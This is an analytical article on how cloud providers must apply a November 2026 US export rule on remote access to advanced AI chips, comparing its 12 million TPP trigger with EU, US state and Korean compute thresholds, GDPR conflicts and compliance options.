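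If the data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, the rule treats that as a red flag and presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier can then go ahead without a licence only if it resolves the red flag. The same problem arises if a customer refuses to disclose its owners to the data centre, because the data centre then cannot give the supplier that information.

Even when no licence is needed, the supplier must warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Bureau also expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's customer checks. It can notify a supplier that a particular shipment needs a licence, so there can be no dispute about what the supplier knew.

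These duties reverse the incentive in the 2024 proposal, under which a provider that never looked for training runs was safer than one that looked and found them. A data centre that asks its customers nothing may now be unable to buy chips. But the questions are about names and ownership, and customers can falsify their answers. A Chinese company behind a convincing foreign shell company could pass these checks while renting 50,000 H100s.

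### Where purpose comes back

An operator can apply the trigger to a customer that is itself on the list without knowing what the chips are doing. The operator does need to know when the customer is outside the listed countries but works for someone inside them. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the preamble extends the control to a data centre whose customer trains AI models for a company in one of those countries, takes part in training them, or merely provides the company with models. Jones Day reads the rule the same way.

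Suppose a start-up owned and based in Singapore rents 2,000 H100s in Japan. The operator needs no licence if the start-up trains a model for itself and sells nothing to companies on the list, but it does need one if the start-up trains the same model under contract for a company in Shanghai. The chips, the rental and the telemetry could be identical. Even a perfect classifier would show only that the start-up was training something, so the operator has to rely on a declaration or see the contract.

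Counting capacity is even harder when the customer is providing models. A developer might rent 2,000 H100s to run a chatbot, with a tenth of its use coming from Chinese companies. The rental is far above the trigger if the operator counts all of it, but far below if the operator counts only the tenth that serves those companies, about 200 chips. To find that tenth, someone would have to examine the developer's customer list, which a cloud provider normally doesn't see.

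Purpose also matters for the rule's main exception, which covers commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop or posts on social media. No licence is needed if the data centre provides computing only for such a system and the supplier reports the arrangement. The rule, as quoted by WilmerHale, requires the system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting. The system also can't generate new content.

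A data centre that relies on this exception has to know what kind of AI it is hosting. It would need to distinguish software that ranks existing posts from software that writes new ones, and the classifiers described earlier were not tested on this. Detecting training would not help much, since developers train recommender systems too. Because of the word "exclusively", a single correct classification would not be enough either. A customer could run a recommender system all day and a language model at night, so the data centre would have to monitor continuously or trust the customer.

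### Customers already on the machines

A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing to companies on the list has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, although WilmerHale think the Bureau probably means the 12 million TPP trigger. A data centre that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", which could block its next order of chips.

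Some of these arrangements may also fall under an older control that does not depend on the 12 million TPP figure. Since November 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips to companies headquartered in the listed countries, even if they are located elsewhere. The Bureau now says this control also applies when such a company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 per cent of the data centre's computing.

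The two tests can give different results. If a Chinese company uses 120 of the 200 H100s in a small data centre, it uses 60 per cent of the computing power but only 1.9 million TPP, so it meets the older test but not the new one. If it uses 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a larger data centre, it uses 10 per cent of the computing power but 15.8 million TPP, so it meets only the new test. If it uses 700 of those 10,000, it meets neither.

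The Bureau's reading of the older control would make some past rentals illegal, and the Bureau has told companies to disclose violations voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past arrangements "contestable". According to National Law Review, many companies had thought such rentals were lawful because the 2023 text did not expressly mention selling computing as a service.

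### Capacity against operations

A cloud provider can count rented capacity much more easily than a run's operations. It can work out the capacity from the customer's order, without installing sensors, guessing the utilisation or finding out whether the chips sat idle. Counting capacity also avoids the disputes over failed runs, synthetic data and merged models, because the rule does not depend on the total operations used to train any model.

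But the trigger cannot identify the models that a compute threshold is meant to catch. The examples below compare the trigger with the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. They assume that each customer is a Chinese company renting outside the United States and that any training uses 16-bit precision at 34 per cent utilisation.

| Rental | Above 12 million TPP? | Above 10^25 operations for one model? |
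|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s for 18 months, training one model | No | Yes, about 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 H100s for a day, training one model | Yes | No, about 2.9 × 10^23 |
| 2,000 H100s for a year, running a finished chatbot | Yes | No, none of it is training |

The first customer is unusual, since few developers would spend 18 months on a run that a larger cluster could finish in three. The other two are much more common. The trigger would therefore miss few large training runs but flag many customers who had not carried one out.

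That would be a serious fault in a rule meant only to find large runs, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has a broader aim. It says it wants to keep listed companies from computing power that they could use for "training or running" advanced models. On that view, the capacity itself is the risk, so the chatbot is a proper target and the rule needs only to establish how much computing the customer could do.

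A false alarm also does more harm here than in an identity check, because it leads to a licence application and the customer may lose its machines while the government decides. The Bureau will review applications case by case, so an applicant can at least explain what the chips are for. A government official, rather than the provider, will then have to judge that purpose from much the same evidence.

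A fixed TPP figure also covers more customers over time, because smaller companies will be able to afford 12 million TPP as each generation of chips makes computing cheaper. Reaching that figure takes 95 servers of H100s but only 28 of B300s. A TPP limit still won't go out of date as quickly as a limit on the number of chips, because it accounts for faster chips.

### For and against the rule

The US government argues that renting chips gives a company nearly everything that owning them would. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the same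 idea as treating remote access like a physical shipment of chips to China. Import patterns offer some support for the government's argument. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly among importers of advanced US chips after controls on China tightened, partly because data centres there were renting computing to Chinese companies.

The Bureau also argues that this much computing could help a foreign government develop weapons or conduct cyber-espionage. Capacity at the trigger is far too small to train a leading model, but about 760 H100s could repeat the Covenant-72B run in roughly three weeks at 34 per cent utilisation. They could also fine-tune or run larger models that someone else had trained. The Bureau's argument therefore supports restricting what listed companies can run more than what they can train from scratch.

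WilmerHale calls the trigger "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, more than twice the new trigger. The comparison is rough, because that allowance limited yearly shipments while the new trigger applies to access at any one time. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the rule to be onerous, since operators must measure aggregate TPP across all their customers and may have to rewrite contracts to learn who their customers' customers are. Both firms advise companies that must comply, so they have reason to emphasise the costs, but the ambiguities they identify are real.

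WilmerHale also objects, more fundamentally, that the Bureau may lack the legal power to do all of this. The Bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill Congress has not passed that would have given it authority over such access. The licence for sellers looks legally safer than the one for operators, because a seller exports chips. An operator that rents out chips it already owns exports nothing in the ordinary sense, so the Bureau can regulate it only by calling a change of customer a transfer.

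## How do differing national rules complicate a provider's duties?

A US company that rents chips in Germany to a customer from Singapore may have to consider American, European and Asian law for a single contract. Most laws based on the number of training operations bind the customer that trains the model, not the provider. The rule that does bind the provider is based on chip capacity. The provider still has to work out which laws apply, which depends on where the customer offers the model, where the chips are and who owns the customer.

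### Numbers and duty-holders

| Law | Number | What it measures | Who owes the duty | What brings a case under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Floating-point operations used to train one model | Model developer | Offering the model on the EU market |
| European Commission guidelines under that Act | 10^23 | The same, on a narrower count, for models that generate language, images or video | Model developer | Offering the model on the EU market |
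| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Integer or floating-point operations used to train one model | Model developer | Users in California can reach the model |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California | Model developer | The model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Operations used to train one model | Model developer | Users in Illinois can reach the model |
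| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26, with further conditions | Total operations used in training | AI business | An effect on the Korean market or users |
| US export rule of November 2026 | 12 million TPP | Chip capacity open to companies from listed countries | Chip supplier, or the data centre's owner or operator | Controlled chips in a data centre outside the US |

The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois's takes effect the same day, but its audits begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* also describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized".

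None of the three laws depends on where the developer has its offices. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they cover practically every major developer worldwide, since users in those states can reach their models. New York's law may go a little further. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes it as applying to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so training a model in a New York data centre might be enough to bring it under the law, even if nobody there used it.

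An earlier version of New York's law would have suited cloud providers better. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains that that version combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost above $100 million, and a provider knows what it charged. The final version dropped the cost test. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the heavier duties now fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure as in California. A provider can't determine a customer's annual revenue from the invoices it sends.

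### Can a regulator demand the provider's records?

The AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from a model's developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model. The Commission has no matching power under the Act over the company that rented out the chips. The state laws are similar. The Illinois requirements summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, which include safety plans, incident reports and yearly independent audits, all fall on developers. An auditor could ask a developer for its cloud invoices, and the developer could authorise the provider to confirm them, but the provider would be doing so to help its customer, without any duty to answer to the state.

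New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) calls for a channel through which any member of the public can report a "critical safety incident". A cloud provider could presumably use it. The incidents covered are events such as a loss of control that injures someone, and a training run does not qualify by crossing 10^26 operations.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of very large clusters to identify any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and keep records for the state's attorney general. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53, which followed a year later, has no such provision.

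The US export rule requires suppliers to hold evidence of a data centre's customer checks and be able to produce it. Those records concern ownership and capacity, so they would not show how many operations were used to train a model. Courts and police can obtain a provider's records with ordinary orders, but only once they have a case to investigate.

### A rental in Germany

Suppose a US provider's data centre in Germany rents 4,000 H100s for 90 days to a Singapore company whose parent is in China. At 34 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, the chips would perform about 1.05 × 10^25 operations. Their combined total processing performance (TPP) is about 63 million.

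| Trigger | Does the rental meet it? | What the provider may not know |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^23 | Yes, after less than a day of training one model | What the model generates, and whether the customer will offer it in the EU |
| EU, 10^25 | Possibly | Utilisation, the number of models, earlier work on them, and whether the customer will offer them in the EU |
| California, New York, Illinois and South Korea, 10^26 | Not with this rental alone | Earlier work on the same model |
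| US proposal of 2024, assuming a threshold of 10^26 | Probably not | Earlier work on the same model |
| US export rule, 12 million TPP | Yes, more than five times over | Who ultimately owns the customer, and whether the chips run only a recommender system |

The EU's 10^25 threshold is the hardest to judge. The customer would cross it at any utilisation above 32.5 per cent if it trained one model throughout, so a small measurement error could change the result. The AI Act also applies only if the developer offers the model in the EU, so training it in Germany is not enough. The provider can't tell from its telemetry whether the customer plans to offer the model in the EU, and the customer may not have decided yet.

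The provider can be much more confident that this rental alone won't cross the 10^26 threshold, because even at their 8-bit peak the chips could perform only 6.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. But if the customer had already used 9 × 10^25 operations to train the same model elsewhere, this rental could take the total just over the threshold. New York's definition expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original training run.

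The 2024 proposal would probably not have covered this customer even if Commerce had finalised it. If a separate German subsidiary ran the data centre, the rental would have fallen outside the proposal however many operations the training run used.

Under the November rule, by contrast, the provider needs only its order form and the name of the parent company. If the chips are already in Germany serving other customers, the provider must get a licence before giving this customer access. The older 50 per cent test would also apply if the site had fewer than 8,000 H100s in total.

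The two governments would also act at very different times. The US would have to grant its licence before the rental began. Under the AI Act, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. At 34 per cent utilisation, the customer would reach 10^25 operations on the 87th day. If it had not planned to reach that total, its notification deadline would fall about ten days after the rental ended.

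### How the answer changes with the facts

Changing one fact about the rental can remove a duty without changing anything the chips do.

| Change to the German case | EU threshold of 10^25 | US export rule |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are in Texas | No change | No longer applies |
| The chips are in Singapore | No change | Still applies |
| A German company owns the data centre | No change | Still applies |
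| The customer's ultimate parent is in Singapore | No change | Applies only if the customer works for a company from a listed country |
| The customer never offers the model in the EU | No longer applies | No change |
| The customer only runs a finished chatbot | No new training to count | Still applies |

The export rule applies to the chip, so replacing the American provider with a German one makes no difference. Mondaq (2026) warned before the November rule that non-US data centres could be liable for restricted chips or customers in their buildings, including those that arrive "indirectly through tenants or sub-tenants". An operator that only rents space to the servers' owners would therefore need to know who was using its tenants' machines.

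The capacity rule applies to the customer despite its Singapore address. US export law also requires a separate licence to send the chips to Singapore, but according to National Law Review, buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. The American provider could therefore bring the chips into Singapore without that separate licence, but would still need a licence to rent them to this customer.

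Some duties apply to a site regardless of who its customers are. EU energy law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. The 4,000 H100s alone can draw 2.8 megawatts, so the German site would have to report. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions a statement by Malaysia's trade minister that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Such figures could help a government find large clusters but would not identify the customers using them.

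### Counting and nationality

A provider can't convert a compute total under one law into a total under another without knowing more about the training run. The EU's threshold refers to floating-point operations, while the American state laws also count integer operations. Nearly all large training runs use floating-point numbers today, so the difference is small. If developers moved part of their training to integers, a literal reading of the EU and state laws would give different totals for the same run, adding to the disagreements over synthetic data and failed runs.

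The rules also differ in whose operations count. Under the New York amendment, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. A company that fine-tunes another firm's enormous model for an hour would therefore probably not qualify. But the amendment defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If the Singapore company and its parent each trained part of one model, New York could arguably treat them as one developer and add their operations together.

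Each law treats ownership differently. Under the 2024 US proposal, the Singapore company would have counted as foreign whoever owned it, because it was not American. Under the November rule, it counts because of its Chinese parent. The parent's nationality doesn't matter under the EU or New York rules, but New York includes affiliates' revenue, so a small Singapore company whose parent has high revenue could owe the heavier duties if it trained a model above 10^26 operations.

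The parent is not always obvious. The 2024 proposal applied to owners of at least 25 per cent, but the November rule sets no minimum share for its checks on ownership and control. Holland & Knight think this extends the definition of an ultimate parent to cover control as well as ownership. A Chinese investor with 20 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint most of the board might then count as the parent, but a provider checking only for majority owners would miss it. China is one of more than twenty countries concerned, according to Katten, who also list Cambodia, Iraq and Lebanon.

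One US policy sets no numerical threshold. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes May 2025 guidance in which the Bureau of Industry and Security treated supplying cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use. A customer with 700 H100s is below the 12 million TPP trigger, but the guidance would still give a supplier reason to ask what the customer was training and for whom.

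### When one country forbids what another demands

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the law most likely to stop the German data centre from sending customer information to Washington. It protects personal data, which includes a shareholder's passport, the email address of the person who manages the account and often the IP addresses from which staff connect. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to collect much of this. Information about the company itself, such as the number of chips it uses, their capacity and the name of its corporate parent, is not normally personal data.

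To send personal data to a US agency, the provider would have to satisfy two parts of the GDPR.

1. **A legal basis for disclosing it.** One accepted basis is a legal obligation, but the obligation has to come from the EU or a member state, so an American regulation does not count. The provider could instead argue that it has a legitimate interest in obeying US law. It would then have to show that the person's own interests did not outweigh this.

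2. **A ground for sending it abroad.** A 2023 Commission decision allows transfers to US companies that have joined a privacy framework, but a government agency is not such a company. Under Article 48, an order from a foreign authority is not enough by itself unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Other grounds exist, including one for important public interests, but EU or national law has to recognise the interest.

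A serious breach can cost a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But the rules do not always conflict, because the privacy framework allows member companies to make disclosures that US regulations require. If the German site had already lawfully sent a record to the provider's American headquarters, the provider could disclose it more easily from there than from Germany.

Leaving out individuals' names would avoid most of the GDPR problem but might raise other legal problems. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to guard non-personal data held in the EU against foreign government access that would conflict with EU or member-state law. It is less clear whether this covers a provider's own readings of power and network traffic or only what customers store. EU trade-secret law permits disclosures that EU or member-state law requires, but has no equivalent exception for disclosures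 that American law requires.

The US Stored Communications Act restricts what an American provider can volunteer to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as a US federal, state or local body. The provider could therefore apparently give the European Commission customer records that it could not volunteer to the US Commerce Department, though it could not give the Commission the customer's content. But the EU's AI Act doesn't require it to share these records, and the provider's contract with the customer would probably forbid doing so.

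China's Data Security Law may also create difficulties for the Chinese parent. It forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The ban might cover ownership papers that pass from the parent to the provider, then to a chip supplier and finally to the Bureau. A cautious parent could refuse to supply them, which would raise a red flag for the chip supplier even if nobody had tried to hide anything.

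A licence is easier to reconcile with these laws than a secret report would be. The Singapore company wants the chips, so it has a reason to help with the application, and it can send its owners' details to the Bureau itself. Under a duty like the one Commerce proposed in 2024, the provider would have to report a customer that might not know about the report and would gain nothing from it.

### One screen for everyone

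The simplest policy is to question every customer above a single size, whatever country the customer is in. The lowest legal threshold, 10^23 operations, would be a poor basis for that size because seven H100s running at their 8-bit peak for 90 days could reach it. The provider would then have to question almost anyone who kept one eight-chip server for three months, which no law requires.

A line at 10 million TPP, or about 630 H100s or 280 B200s, would be more useful. It is safely below the US trigger. Over 90 days at the 8-bit peak, hardware with that rating could perform at most 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's higher threshold. A provider could therefore use one line for both kinds of rule, whatever the chip, but would also need a running count of operations for longer rentals.

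The drawback is that many customers would have to answer questions meant for somebody else. A German university that rented 700 H100s for climate research would have to explain whether anyone in Cambodia controlled it. Customers this large usually negotiate with the provider anyway, as Heim and Egan found, so a few extra questions might not add much work. But the GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, so the provider should begin with company names and ask about individuals only if the answers require it.

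### A screen for each region

The provider could instead give each office its own rules. Staff in Germany would apply European law and the export rule, while staff in Texas would not need to measure TPP for section 744.24. Fewer customers would face irrelevant questions, and less personal data would cross borders.

But customers can rent in several regions. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Germany and another 400 in Japan, at sites the provider has linked to share work. Each office would see 6.3 million TPP and approve the rental, but the two rentals total 12.7 million, which is above the trigger. Separate regional counts would also miss a training run split between Germany and Texas. Morrison Foerster's idea of separating the listed companies' computing would help with the capacity total only if the sites actually stopped working as one.

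Providers also need to monitor regional rules constantly. The Bureau of Industry and Security can add countries to its list of destinations that need a licence, and says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. The rule is also interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027. A provider with a dozen regional policies could have to rewrite several after a single US government notice.

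### Refusing the customer

Turning down the Singapore company would avoid the licence application and any argument over its data, but the provider would lose about $43 million in revenue at $5 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan assume. Accepting the company could lead to a penalty if the rental violated export rules. Mondaq puts the maximum civil penalty for an export violation at about $370,000 or twice the violation's value, whichever is greater. If the Bureau valued the violation at the rental price, the maximum would be about $86 million.

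A provider that refuses Chinese customers still has to check ownership to know whom to refuse. An outright ban could also cause difficulties in Germany, where foreign trade rules prohibit residents from declaring that they will take part in a boycott of another country. Declining one rental is probably safe, but a provider would need legal advice about promising an American chip supplier never to serve Chinese companies.

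A less drastic option is a cap. The provider could let companies from listed countries rent up to 757 H100s in total across its linked sites, which keeps them just under 12 million TPP. It would lose only the business that needs a licence. The cap would not cover customers from other countries who train models for Chinese companies, unless the provider also asked customers who their clients are.

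### The same records for different thresholds

A provider can keep one set of records for all these policies, even though their thresholds differ. For each rental, it would record the model, number and location of the chips, and when the customer had access. It would also record the customer's ultimate parent company, measured utilisation if available, and what the customer declared about its models, including any work done elsewhere.

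The provider can work out both the TPP and the likely operations in the German case from those entries. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, the provider would change one number in its software and need no new information from the customer.

US law already requires part of such a record. The monthly reports for chips sent to Singapore and four other countries must list the product name, quantity, TPP, destination and ultimate parents, according to National Law Review. These reports cover shipments rather than rentals, but a provider could use the same fields for both.

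The provider should store personal details in a separate file, in the region where it collected them, and link that file to the technical record by a customer number. Staff elsewhere could then add up a customer's capacity without seeing anyone's passport. The provider could delete the personal file when it no longer needed it, but would have to keep the technical record longer to cover later updates to the model.

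The declaration is the weakest part of the record, but the EU case depends on the facts it contains. If the Singapore company states that it is training three models and will offer none of them in Europe, the provider can check the number of models against its network readings, but it can only wait to see whether the company offers any of them in Europe.
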